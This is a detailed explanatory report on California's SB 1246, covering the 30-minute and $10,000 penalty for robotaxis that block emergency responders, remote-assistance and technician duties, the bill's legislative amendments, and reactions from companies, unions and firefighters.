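# Reactions to California's 30-Minute Penalty for Robotaxis That Block Emergency Responders

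## What the law requires and when the 30 minutes begin

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Companies need a deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run robotaxis commercially in the state, and three held one in July 2026. When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, the crew has no driver to wave aside. Senate Bill 1246, by State Senator Dave Cortese, will let a city or county ask a court for up to $10,000 for each driverless vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official asks the company for a technician.

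The measure that drew attention in October 2026 is a statute, not a regulation, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists July 1, 2028 as the date its provisions become operative, so no company can incur the penalty before then. Committee analyses from the summer describe earlier drafts; the enacted text is Chapter 1021 of the Statutes of 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints in full. The statute uses the term "autonomous vehicle manufacturer" for a robotaxi operator, and under existing law that term includes a company that only adds the self-driving technology to someone else's car.

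### How a stopped robotaxi gets help

When a robotaxi has a fault or meets a scene it cannot handle, its own software acts first, bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. That definition, from California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its testing regulations, does not require the car to stop out of the way. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the deployment regulations requires companies to describe how a failing vehicle will leave active lanes, but only "to the extent practicable", so a robotaxi stopped across an intersection may be working as designed.

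If the car cannot continue alone, a remote assistant helps it. SB 1246 takes its definition of this job almost word for word from the DMV. The assistant is a person outside the driver's seat who gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue. The assistant can also alert the software that it needs to fall back to a safe stop, and can set it new goals or tasks, but the definition excludes driving. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about the job in February 2026, described the help as approvals or clarifications for a confusing situation. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the office that under the industry guidance it follows, the driving system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion". Advice cannot help a car whose software has crashed or whose data link is down.

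Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver can brake, steer, accelerate or shift gears in real time from a distance. The DMV's requirements for remote drivers include a special permit, a valid license for the previous three years and no drunk-driving conviction in the previous ten. The requirements for remote assistants are less strict: training and a valid driver's license. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said that its assistants do not steer or drive, and that only its Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

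When nobody can move the car remotely, someone has to go to it, and SB 1246 calls this person a local incident technician. Technicians must work for the operator or for a contractor, and the contractor must either employ at least 50 of them or use a tow company that already has a towing arrangement with the Highway Patrol, local police or a transportation agency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called the 50-person minimum in an earlier draft of the bill "seemingly arbitrary", because a small tow company nearby might clear the street sooner. A technician must be authorized to coordinate with officials on the operator's behalf and be able to move the car manually or tow it. Police and firefighters can sometimes move the car without waiting for a technician, since state law already gives them access to the manual override in cars that have one.

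### The duties already in force

Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, has governed the early part of this sequence since July 1, 2026. The DMV included the law's requirements in regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026. An operator must keep a free emergency telephone line for officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. A person who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device so that an official next to it can reach such a person just as quickly. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

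The 30 seconds measure how quickly a human answers. They put no limit on how long the car then stays where it is.

AB 1777 also lets officials close an area to driverless vehicles by sending an "emergency geofencing message", which can be as simple as a street address or an intersection. Within two minutes of the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside must exit and no others may enter, but neither the statute nor the regulations set a time by which the last car must be gone. Commenters objected that the DMV's draft went further than AB 1777, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department amended its definition to match the statute's duty to "issue direction".

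The DMV enforces these duties through the company's permit. It can restrict or suspend a permit, and it cannot renew or expand one unless the company certifies that it complies. AB 1777 creates no fine that cities can seek, and it does not require a company to send anyone to the scene. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) wrote on behalf of the League of California Cities that without this requirement, local emergency crews may have to deal with the stranded car themselves.

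### What SB 1246 adds

The core of the new law, section 38801 of the Vehicle Code, requires operators to arrange their staffing so that technicians leave immediately in two situations. The first is when the company receives notice, "electronically or otherwise", of a crash or other incident that has immobilized a vehicle, obstructed traffic or emergency access, created a road hazard or made on-site help necessary. This doesn't require a call from the authorities. The second is when the company receives a request from an emergency response official or a 911 dispatch center. Because operators must already monitor every car continuously, they will often receive electronic notice before a firefighter calls.

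SB 1246 also broadens who counts as an emergency response official. The term already covered dispatchers, police officers and first responders. For the purposes of the new chapter, it now includes public agency staff who work in traffic control, traffic enforcement or parking enforcement.

The law has separate rules for shared faults that can strand many cars at once. They cover failures of software, communications or navigation that immobilize, or are likely to immobilize, "a substantial number" of one company's vehicles in a local jurisdiction. The Legislature did not specify how many vehicles count as "substantial". If such a failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response, the company must immediately tell the affected cities and counties, including their dispatchers, where the vehicles are and what condition they are in. The duty to send technicians is weaker than in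 the ordinary case because it applies only "where appropriate" and only to vehicles that the company cannot recover remotely.

For commercial vehicles that lack manual controls such as a steering wheel, pedals and an override, remote staff must be able, on request, to put the car in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it still. If the car still cannot be moved, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck, whichever the official asks for. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), describes this as remote shutdown or movement "by emergency officials", but under the statute the officials give the directions and the company's staff work the controls.

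Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid for driving in California, but these requirements don't apply to remote assistants. In the act's findings, the Legislature states that people who provide "remote input" must be in the country to avoid communication delays, but no operative section requires this of remote assistants. The Star reported in February 2026 that two of Waymo's four remote assistance centers are in the Philippines, and the final text would not force the company to close them.

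The law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The operator calculates that maximum from its own hazard analysis and capacity planning. An exception covers cars that lose their cellular connection through a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's direct control. The law sets no fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although GovBuddy's summary above the statute still lists one from an older draft.

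Operators must also keep records of technicians' response times and of how they handled immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, fleetwide failures and officials' requests. They submit these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV publishes summary statistics for each company, which will let outsiders compare how fast each operator's help arrives.

By July 1, 2028, the day the law starts to apply, the DMV must also adopt guidelines on reasonable response times for technicians. It must consider whether the area is urban or rural, how serious the incident is, whether the car is on a freeway or an evacuation route, and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. These guidelines are separate from the 30-minute threshold, which is the same across the state. The DMV could, for example, expect a technician within 15 minutes downtown and within an hour in the mountains.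 The law sets no fine just for missing a guideline.

### How the $10,000 penalty works

Section 38806 sets the penalties, which are civil. A violation of the chapter is not a crime. The larger penalty applies to a driverless vehicle "operating as a commercial vehicle", which includes a robotaxi with paying passengers.

The vehicle must obstruct or otherwise interfere with an emergency event, an emergency operation or a law enforcement operation. The statute defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The Legislature did not define "obstruction" or "interference", and "interference" is a broad term. A robotaxi resting on a fire hose or stuck inside a police cordon could qualify even if it isn't blocking a lane. One that only delays a bus would not qualify, although the company would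 still have to send a technician.

The 30 minutes run "from the moment an emergency response official requests a local incident technician". The official can make the request over the emergency line or through the car's voice device. Parking enforcement officers now count as emergency response officials, so their requests also start the clock. Earlier events do not, including the stop itself, the car's automatic alert to the company, the official's first call, an instruction to move the car or a geofencing message. A complaint from a passerby has no effect on the clock.

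Section 38801 is not entirely clear about how early an official may request a technician. One part lets an official make the request after determining that remote staff are "unable to reasonably address" the problem. Another part requires dispatch upon an official's request, without that condition, and the penalty clause mentions only the request. An operator could argue that a request made before its remote staff had tried anything does not start the 30 minutes. That argument looks weak because the official decides whether remote help is enough, and can do so within seconds of seeing a disabled car. A fire department that wants the earliest possible deadline has good reason to ask for a technician in its first call.

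To avoid the $10,000 penalty, the company must end the obstruction within 30 minutes; getting a technician to the car in that time is not enough. A technician who arrives after 25 minutes and needs ten more to free the car misses the limit. If a remote assistant moves the car out of the way after 20 minutes, the penalty does not apply, even if the technician has not arrived. The law is harder to apply when the emergency begins after the request. Suppose a traffic officer requests a technician for a stalled robotaxi, a fire engine comes up behind it 20 minutes later, and the car leaves 15 minutes after that. The car leaves 35 minutes after the request but has obstructed an emergency operation for only 15 minutes. The natural reading is that no penalty applies, though a city attorney could argue the opposite from the same sentence.

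The maximum penalty is $10,000 per vehicle, whether a car blocks an ambulance for 31 minutes after the request or for three hours. If ten cars failed at once, the operator could owe up to $100,000, but the city would have to show that each car obstructed or interfered with an emergency or police operation for long enough. The statute does not settle whether a single request for help with all ten would start the 30-minute period for each car.

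Only a city attorney or a county counsel can bring the case, so neither the delayed fire crew nor the DMV can sue under this section. A city sues over violations within its limits, and a county over those in its unincorporated areas. The court decides whether to impose a penalty and how large to make it. It must consider the violation's seriousness, duration and consequences; its interference with emergency response, traffic or public safety; any previous violations by the company; and any other relevant mitigating or aggravating circumstances. It may also consider causes beyond the company's reasonable control. The clause does not depend on fault, so an operator whose technician left at once but sat in traffic for half an hour has still crossed the threshold and must rely on the court's discretion to reduce or waive the penalty. Any money goes to the city or county that sued, which also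 keeps any other enforcement powers it has.

### The separate penalty of up to $5,000

The smaller penalty, a maximum of $5,000 per violation, applies only to section 38801, which covers sending technicians and reporting fleetwide failures. This is narrower than SFCTA's description of the penalty as covering "other violations". SB 1246 sets no fine for a late data report, a remote driver in the wrong country or too little communications capacity, which fall under a different section.

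Failure to dispatch a technician falls under section 38801, and no 30-minute wait applies to it. The company must dispatch one "immediately", which the Legislature did not define, so the violation is complete once the company fails to do so. A violation can occur without an emergency, and even without a request if the company already had notice that its car was immobilized or in the way. Section 38806 does not make the two penalties exclusive, so an operator that ignored a firefighter's request and left its car in place for 40 minutes could apparently face up to $15,000 for one vehicle.

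### One blocked fire engine, minute by minute

Suppose that a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and blocks a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

| Minute | Event | Time on the penalty clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi stops in front of the engine, and the company receives an automatic alert | Not running |
| 1 | A firefighter calls the emergency line, and a person answers within 30 seconds | Not running |
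| 2 to 5 | A remote assistant tries to get the car moving and fails | Not running |
| 6 | The firefighter asks for a technician | 0 minutes |
| 34 | The technician drives the car away | 28 minutes |

The obstruction lasted 34 minutes, but the city cannot seek the $10,000 penalty because only 28 of those minutes came after the firefighter asked for a technician. The statute requires more than 30 minutes, so the car could have stayed until minute 36 without triggering the penalty. If the firefighter had asked at minute 2, the car's removal at minute 34 would have come 32 minutes after the request, and the city could have sought the penalty.

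The smaller penalty follows a different timeline because the company's duty to send a technician arguably began at minute 0, when it had notice that its car was blocking emergency access. The firefighter asked for a technician at minute 6. If the company's records showed that the technician didn't leave until minute 15, the city attorney could seek up to $5,000 for the delay.

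## What robotaxi companies said and how the bill changed

The March 2026 version of SB 1246 included a $10,000 penalty but not the 30-minute wait. An operator could face the penalty as soon as its driverless car interfered with an emergency, and smaller fines covered cars that only blocked traffic. The Assembly Transportation Committee added the wait and removed the smaller fines in June. That spring, the industry had told legislators that no company could meet the bill's time limits.

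### Who opposed the bill

Legislative committees publish lists of the groups for and against a bill, and these show when each company took a side. The opponents in the Senate Transportation Committee's April analysis included the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, along with business organizations and several companies that build or automate trucks, but no robotaxi operators. By April 21, the Senate Judiciary Committee's list included Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and Nuro, which makes driving software for a planned robotaxi service with Lucid and Uber. Tesla was not on the Senate's May 14 list but was on the Assembly Transportation Committee's June 22 list.

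Waymo, which runs the state's only full commercial robotaxi service, does not appear under its own name on any of these lists or on the Communications and Conveyance Committee's July 1 list. It did state a position at the Assembly hearing on June 22. According to CalMatters' transcript, Sarah Boot, speaking for the industry association, softened its position from opposition to "oppose unless amended". When the chair then invited other opponents to speak, Waymo's representative, Camille Wagner, echoed the earlier comments and said that the bill needed a "few refinements" but was "moving in the right direction". Tesla's representative also echoed the concerns but kept Tesla in opposition. The committees' lists don't name the association's members, so they don't show whether Boot was also speaking for Waymo.

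The company with the most cars on California's streets was therefore among the mildest critics. Tesla had less at stake at the time. In April the Senate Transportation Committee's staff wrote that Tesla would not count as an operator under the bill, because its system still needed an attentive human driver. Tesla presumably opposed the bill because of cars it hoped to run later.

These statements came more than three months before Governor Newsom signed the law. The speakers had just seen the committee's amendments, which included the 30-minute wait, and Boot said the association's members were still reviewing them. Neither she nor the representatives of Waymo and Tesla mentioned the 30 minutes, and the text changed again over the summer. Their remarks therefore show how the companies saw a late draft, not how they reacted to the final threshold.

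### The case for waiting

The association mainly wanted the Legislature to see how the state's new rules worked before adding others. At the Senate hearing on April 7, which CalMatters also transcribed, Boot reminded senators that AB 1777 and the DMV's new regulations would take effect that summer, and said companies had spent two years preparing for them. She also objected to a clause that made three violations grounds for losing a permit. She argued that this clause, together with a ten-minute limit for getting a technician to the scene, "could act like a de facto ban".

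The clause was milder than that phrase suggests. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, three violations would have allowed regulators to suspend, revoke or modify a permit after a formal hearing, and one possible outcome was a smaller fleet. The worry had some basis, though, because a company that missed the ten-minute limit every week would always have been open to suspension. CalMatters' digest of the enacted law mentions no three-violation rule.

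In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, a coalition complained that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, while the DMV's regulations set different requirements for the two jobs. The March text did require the same license for both and counted either toward the same staffing ratio. The final law distinguishes between the two jobs.

The Assembly Transportation Committee agreed that some of the bill's provisions repeated existing duties, because the DMV already required companies to report immobilizations and to prepare plans for dealing with police and firefighters. The committee also noted that the DMV had just gained the power to impose sanctions short of suspension, such as limits on a company's fleet size, hours or service area.

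Senator Dave Cortese replied in April that AB 1777 was "in effect a subset" of what his bill addressed. He said it set no qualifications for remote staff and no time for getting help to the scene. He was right about the statute. The DMV's regulations did set license and training standards for remote staff, but they set no time for getting help to the scene, and waiting to see how the rules performed would not have changed that. Cortese told the committee that waiting for the DMV "might be awfully late". When the department issued its rules, he said that they "reinforce exactly why I introduced Senate Bill 1246".

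The law's start date gave the association much of the trial period it wanted. Companies and regulators will have two years of experience with the 30-second telephone rule before any city can seek a penalty under SB 1246. But the Legislature passed the bill before seeing the results, despite the association's objection to doing so.

### No comparable law, and existing training

In its letter to the Assembly Transportation Committee, the association wrote that the bill had no equivalent elsewhere in the United States. That is a weak objection on its own, since few states have had as many driverless cars to regulate. The association also wanted the DMV's new rules to go ahead, even though Boot had told senators they would be the most comprehensive in the country.

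The objection is stronger for vehicle design, where a rule in one state can force a company to build a different car. The March text required every driverless commercial vehicle to have an "emergency steering wheel" that firefighters and others could reach. Waymo's cars already had steering wheels, but Zoox builds a car without one and would have had to redesign it or leave the state. The Assembly committee warned that federal law generally stops states from setting vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones.

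The committee decided to require an override only in cars that already had controls, and to rely on remote staff for the others. Boot called this "a significant improvement" but said California was still moving into vehicle design. The digest of the final law no longer mentions an override requirement for cars with controls.

The association also argued that the bill ignored the industry's work with emergency services. It wrote that companies had put "significant resources" into training police and firefighters and were in daily contact with them. Such training helps when a car can be moved by hand, but it helps less when the car has no controls or won't respond to anyone. The final law makes the training more uniform by requiring the state commission that sets police training standards to write guidelines for what companies teach and to approve their material. The commission may charge fees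 to cover the cost.

### Rules about means and rules about results

The most general argument against the bill came from outside the industry. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment that the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation sent to Cortese on April 17, objected to "prescriptive" rules. Such rules specify the means, such as how many people a company must employ, whereas performance-based rules set the result and let the company decide how to achieve it.

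The foundation's best example was the staffing ratio, which in March required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. It pointed out that the ratio wasn't tied to how often the cars needed help per hour, trip or mile. If each of 300 cars needed help once an hour, for one minute each time, the work would take 300 minutes per hour and keep five people busy. If the cars needed help ten times as often, the company would need 50 people. The March ratio would have required 100 in both cases.

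Average demand is a poor guide to staffing for emergencies, though. When a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, and a company staffed for an ordinary hour would have had far too few people. A ratio is crude, but it guarantees some spare capacity on such a day. The final law comes closer to the foundation's approach, but its weakness is that each operator estimates its own peak demand for remote help.

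Reason Foundation also cited a 1995 federal statute and a White House circular as evidence of a long bipartisan preference for performance standards. Both were directed at federal agencies, so they carry little weight for a state legislature. The distinction between performance standards and other rules is more useful, though it doesn't always favor the companies. The 30-minute penalty is performance-based because a company can avoid it with remote help, a technician or a tow truck. The earlier deadlines for clearing a blocked lane were also performance-based, but the Assembly committee removed them.

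### Staffing and where the jobs should be

SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, sponsored the bill. Its members include public employees who deal with stalled robotaxis. Sterling Haywood, a San Francisco parking control officer and union member, told senators on April 7 that a colleague had climbed into a driverless car and moved it during Super Bowl weekend. City workers, he said, "shouldn't be treated as roadside assistance for private AV companies". Rideshare drivers from the California Gig Workers Union also supported the bill at both hearings. Robotaxis compete with them for passengers, so the campaign was about work as well as public safety.

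Through May, the bill included a disputed requirement that remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians be in the United States and hold a California driver's license. According to the Senate floor analysis, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants working at any time, half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The location rule would have excluded the assistants in the Philippines. The license rule would have been a problem for nearly all of them, because only California residents can get a California license.

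Matt Lege of SEIU California told the Assembly committee that keeping the jobs in the country would be safer because workers would know the local roads better and signals would have less distance to travel. According to the committee's summary, the union also argued that because driverless cars replace American drivers, the jobs they create should be in the United States.

The committee wrote that remote assistants should not need an American license because they do not drive. It added that the US Supreme Court has generally been skeptical of state laws that make residency a condition of employment, and that the license rule would have shut out Americans in other states. The signal-delay argument is also strongest for remote drivers, who need to see the road without a lag while steering a moving car. A remote assistant helping a stopped car can tolerate a short delay. Knowledge of local roads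 could matter for both jobs, but a worker in Michigan may not know San Francisco's streets any better than a worker in Manila.

SEIU got little of what it wanted, because the final law's location rule covers only remote drivers, and Waymo says it does not use them.

Lawmakers also weakened the staffing requirement, from one remote worker for every three robotaxis to one for every five in May, before the Assembly committee removed it in June. Waymo reported about 70 assistants for a fleet of roughly 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Each assistant probably covered fewer cars in practice, because not every car is in service at once. Still, the May version would have required 60 remote workers for every 300 cars in service, compared with about seven at Waymo's reported ratio.

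The committee acknowledged research that supported a ratio of about one person for every five cars, but thought the same research showed that one person could safely supervise more. It also expected the technology to improve and did not want to fix a number in statute. The association had asked legislators to first see whether the 30-second rule worked. But a company could meet that rule with a large call center and still have too few people who can get cars moving again.

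### How the time limits and fines changed

The Senate passed the bill with the ratio, the deadlines and all the fines still in it. The votes were 8 to 3 in the Transportation Committee, 9 to 3 in Judiciary, 5 to 2 in Appropriations and 27 to 9 on the floor. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, voted no in Judiciary, so opposition did not follow party lines exactly. The largest cuts to the bill came in the Assembly on June 22.

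| Provision | March | May | June amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff to robotaxis | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | Struck | No ratio |
| Technician's arrival | 10 minutes | 20 minutes in 90% of cases, or a DMV limit | DMV guidelines | DMV guidelines |
| Deadline to move a drivable car | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Struck | None |
| Deadline if the car needs a technician or tow | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Struck | None |
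| Fine for a drivable car blocking the way over 5 minutes | $1,000 | $1,000 | Struck | None |
| Fine for any obstruction over 30 minutes | $5,000 | Uncertain | Struck | None |
| Fine for interfering with an emergency | $10,000, no minimum time | $10,000, no minimum time | $10,000, over 30 minutes after a request | Up to $10,000, over 30 minutes after a request |

Legislative records conflict on how the bill limited technicians' arrival times in May. The Senate Appropriations Committee recorded an amendment requiring technicians to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, and the floor analysis repeated it. The Assembly analysis of the May 18 text instead describes the DMV setting a maximum time by regulation and gives no number of minutes.

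The fine for an obstruction of more than 30 minutes is also uncertain, because the Assembly analysis misprints it as "$30,00". It cannot have been $30,000, because fines for obstructing vehicles range from $1,000 to $10,000 in the same document. The amount was $5,000 in March. By May it may have fallen to $3,000, or the analyst may have mistyped an unchanged figure.

The process for collecting fines also changed. Early drafts allowed cities and counties to impose the fines, and Cortese's office told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it wanted them to work like traffic tickets. The committee's staff replied that a court would probably not read the text that way. At the request of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the June amendments gave the task to city attorneys and county counsels, and the final law leaves the decision to a judge. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer to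 setting critical safety*, an article by SEIU 1021, the union's Northern California local, still described the bill as letting local governments impose fines. Cities will probably seek fewer penalties if they must file a lawsuit for each one instead of issuing a ticket.

### Why the committee chose one penalty with a 30-minute wait

The committee objected to a maximum arrival time mainly because of traffic. It wrote that such a limit "effectively sets an AV company up for failure" because nobody can predict road conditions. It cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and a survey finding that Los Angeles drivers lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. But it recognized that cars stalled in active emergencies are a problem, and it kept a penalty for those cases.

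Opponents had already argued against the ten-minute limit. Chris Childs, a retired assistant commissioner of the California Highway Patrol, told senators that he had often taken longer than ten minutes to reach an emergency with his lights and siren on. In its letter, the coalition noted that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes, and said that some highway exits are more than 60 miles apart, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. That figure looks wrong, since California numbers its exits by the mile and the gap should be about 28 miles, though a technician still couldn't drive that far in ten minutes.

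These examples are better evidence against a ten-minute limit on remote highways than against a fixed limit in cities. Commute times depend on how far people live from their jobs, but an operator can choose where its technicians wait and add more of them in busy districts. Lost time of 87 hours a year is about 20 minutes per working day, which a company could plan for. Many of the bill's opponents were truck developers, for whom long empty highways are a central concern. Cortese told the Senate committee that the bill was not about tractor-trailers, but according to the July analysis, its definition of a commercial vehicle included those carrying freight. A separate standard for cities would have addressed much of the objection, and the May version already addressed some of it by allowing one late arrival in ten.

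The $1,000 fine had a five-minute limit for cars that could still drive, which remote staff might move without sending anyone. If the car needed a technician or a tow truck, the company had 30 minutes. The committee also missed this distinction when it called it unrealistic to fine a company because a car stalls for five minutes without a technician on the scene. It could have kept the distinction and still dropped the arrival times.

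A better argument for some minimum duration is that, under the March text, a robotaxi that briefly hesitated in front of an ambulance might have cost its operator $10,000, and a human driver can make the same mistake. Senator Tony Strickland, who voted against the bill, told the April hearing that people whose cars break down often wait 15 or 20 minutes for a tow truck, and he wanted legislators to judge driverless cars by the same standard. The comparison is imperfect because the driver of a broken-down car is usually there to put it in neutral and help push it aside, but it supports giving companies a reasonable time to act.

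The committee did not explain why that time should be 30 minutes. The number may have come from the bill's deadline for cars that needed a technician or a tow. If so, the committee made the deadline more lenient, because it had started when the company detected the obstruction and now starts when an official makes a request. The committee also accepted for emergencies the kind of fixed limit that it had called unreasonable elsewhere. A technician stuck behind a crash can still miss a 30-minute deadline, though the final version is less strict because it gives the judge discretion.

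The reduction in penalties is clearest for shorter obstructions. If a robotaxi blocked a fire engine for 25 minutes after the crew asked for a technician, the operator could have owed $10,000 under the March text. Under the final law, it would owe nothing for the obstruction, though it could face the smaller penalty if it failed to send a technician at once. A car that blocked a bus lane for two hours, with no emergency nearby, would have drawn a $5,000 fine under the March text. SB 1246 no longer includes a fine for that obstruction.

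Senator Dave Cortese had presented quick arrival as one of the bill's main benefits. His press release about an early version, *No Driver, No Oversight*, promised first responders "a guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes". In April he told senators that he was open to changing the 10-minute limit, although he noted that few emergency agencies are allowed ten minutes themselves. The bill no longer included the guarantee by June. Cortese accepted the committee's amendments as "a necessary step forward", but said he still wanted more oversight of remote operations and a way for first responders to disable a car without waiting for remote help.

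Lori Wilson, the committee's chair, had shaped the amendments through what she said were many meetings between her staff and the two sides. She considered the DMV's rules comprehensive but told the hearing that companies "can and must do better" when their cars are stuck. Boot thanked her for removing the staffing ratio and most of the fixed response times.

### Changes after June

At the June hearing, Boot asked for less state control over vehicle design, changes to some definitions, and no role for cities in judging whether a company complied with its DMV permit. The July 1 draft still let city attorneys sue over violations of a company's permit or of any regulation that authorized its operations. The final law does not, so the DMV remains responsible for judging a company's general compliance with its permit.

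The definition of a fleetwide failure also became narrower. The July draft included any event that affected or could affect "multiple" vehicles using the same system. The Communications and Conveyance Committee worried that companies would flood dispatchers with notices about minor faults in a few cars. The final text replaced "multiple" with a "substantial number," which should reduce false alarms but leaves companies more room to decide that a failure is too small to report.

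The same committee thought the 50-technician minimum for outside contractors might make the 30-minute deadline harder to meet. Cortese had added the minimum in May, when he dropped a plan for the Highway Patrol to certify technicians, so it may have been meant as a substitute for state certification. But the committee also thought larger contractors might create local jobs, and that technicians who worked regularly with one company would know its cars.

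The final law keeps the 50-person rule but lets smaller contractors qualify by using a tow company that already works with public agencies. Many cities have such companies on call, so this change may do more than the rule itself to get a robotaxi off the street within 30 minutes.

Some of the final provisions are harder on operators. Operators must maintain communications capacity, and traffic and parking enforcement staff can ask for a technician. Neither provision appears in the July summary. The second will let Haywood, the parking officer who testified in April, start the 30-minute clock himself.

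## What firefighters, police and city officials said

The firefighters and police officers who will also be able to start the 30-minute clock backed SB 1246, but their groups did not say at the hearings that it was the right limit. The state's main firefighters' union and its police chiefs supported the bill in April, when it would have required a technician within ten minutes, and kept supporting it after legislators dropped that rule. City officials welcomed the bill too, though some want powers it doesn't give them. A San Francisco supervisor wants to charge companies when their cars get in the way of emergency crews, and San Diego's council wants cities to decide whether robotaxis may operate.

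### Who supported the bill

California Professional Firefighters represents about 37,000 firefighters, emergency medical technicians and paramedics. Its representative, Meagan Subers, testified for the bill on April 7, June 22 and July 1, and it was the only responder group to explain its position at those hearings. Jonathan Feldman of the California Police Chiefs Association attended all three but gave only his name, organization and support, which is all that committees allow from anyone but the main witnesses. Cody Boyles did the same in July for the California Association of Highway Patrolmen, which represents officers and is separate from the Highway Patrol.

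The police chiefs are not on the Assembly's printed lists of supporters. Feldman apologized in July because their updated letter had missed the deadline. The patrol officers' association is on both the June and July lists. Between those dates the bill lost its requirement that the Highway Patrol approve manual overrides, so the association's support evidently didn't depend on that requirement. When the bill reached the governor, Senator Dave Cortese's office named all three groups as supporters in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

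Supporting the law doesn't necessarily mean approving of the 30-minute threshold. A group can want a law that makes companies send technicians and still think the law's largest penalty starts too late. The police groups' support is especially hard to interpret because they gave no reasons.

### What firefighters wanted most

Subers told senators at the April hearing that every local union whose members had dealt with driverless cars made the same "number one request", which was to be able to override the system and move the vehicle themselves (CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2026). They worry about a car that has stopped but is still switched on, because the crew can't tell why it stopped or whether it will start moving again.

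In June, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), she also described crews who answer a call about an unresponsive passenger and find the car locked. A person whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, so neither a technician nor a fine after half an hour would help much.

San Francisco's fire commanders and its firefighters' union had both asked the companies for an override that worked without a call to a remote operator. Subers said they had hoped the companies would agree voluntarily, but years had passed. She said her members did not want to act as roadside assistance, or "triple A," for driverless cars. They wanted the companies to handle ordinary breakdowns and to provide an override for emergencies when nobody could wait for the company.

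Chris Childs, the retired Highway Patrol official who testified against the bill, told the same hearing that an override would put responders in danger. He said it was often safest to leave a vehicle where it was until a specialist could tow it. Senator Caroline Menjivar pointed out that the responders' representative had raised no such danger. Subers answered that she had ordinary robotaxis in mind, not large trucks. Childs then said his concern was mainly about trucks and that police officers move cars all the time, though he had never seen firefighters do it.

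Lori Wilson, chair of the Assembly Transportation Committee, raised a different objection, saying that responders should take their concerns about specially designed vehicles to Congress and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal vehicle safety standards. Her approach respects the division between state and federal powers, but it leaves firefighters waiting for a federal decision that California cannot speed up.

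By July, Subers accepted that the bill would not guarantee firefighters direct access to every car. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Communications and Conveyance* (2026) records her saying that it was still important to make the company act immediately. Assemblymember Josh Hoover asked why the Legislature shouldn't wait to see how AB 1777 worked, since most of that law took effect on the day of the hearing. Subers replied that her organization had not supported AB 1777 because it wanted the law to include more. AB 1777 provides for training on manual overrides, which doesn't help with cars that lack them. She said firefighters had since learned that most companies' vehicles would have neither an override nor a steering wheel.

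That argument was stronger for future fleets than for the current one, which is mostly Waymo cars with steering wheels and an override. For cars without manual controls, the final law relies on remote staff, which works only if the official can reach someone and the company can connect to the car. Subers had complained about that kind of dependence, citing a dispatcher who waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline during the December 2025 blackout. If the remote method fails, the firefighter still has to wait for a technician or a tow truck.

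Firefighters got better reporting of robotaxi incidents. In April, Subers asked for data on crashes and on cars that were stuck in dangerous places or blocking fire stations, so that her members could adapt their training. The quarterly reports that companies must send to the DMV will cover immobilizations and obstructions.

### Whether anyone called 30 minutes too long

No responder group said at the June or July hearings whether 30 minutes was too long or acceptable. Subers twice welcomed "a fine structure" for cars that interfere with emergencies, but did not mention how long the interference had to last.

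Her other remarks suggest that firefighters would not consider half an hour a reasonable wait. In April she told senators that it was sometimes unrealistic to wait for anyone from the company, and in June she called for "immediate action". Adam Wood, a retired San Francisco firefighter, told the Senate Transportation Committee that cars were stuck at intersections for between 20 minutes and almost an hour during the blackout, according to Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access*, an AI-written summary of the testimony. A 20-minute stop could not lead to the $10,000 penalty, even if an official asked for a technician as soon as the car stopped.

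Senator Tony Strickland said in April that ten minutes was "way too long in an emergency situation", but he was arguing that human drivers' broken-down cars often block the road for longer. Senator Dave Cortese gave the example of a person trapped under a car whose operator's technician takes 15 minutes to arrive, while firefighters have no way to control the vehicle. Both senators were discussing the ten-minute arrival rule, but their reasoning implies that a car could do serious harm well before the threshold in the final law.

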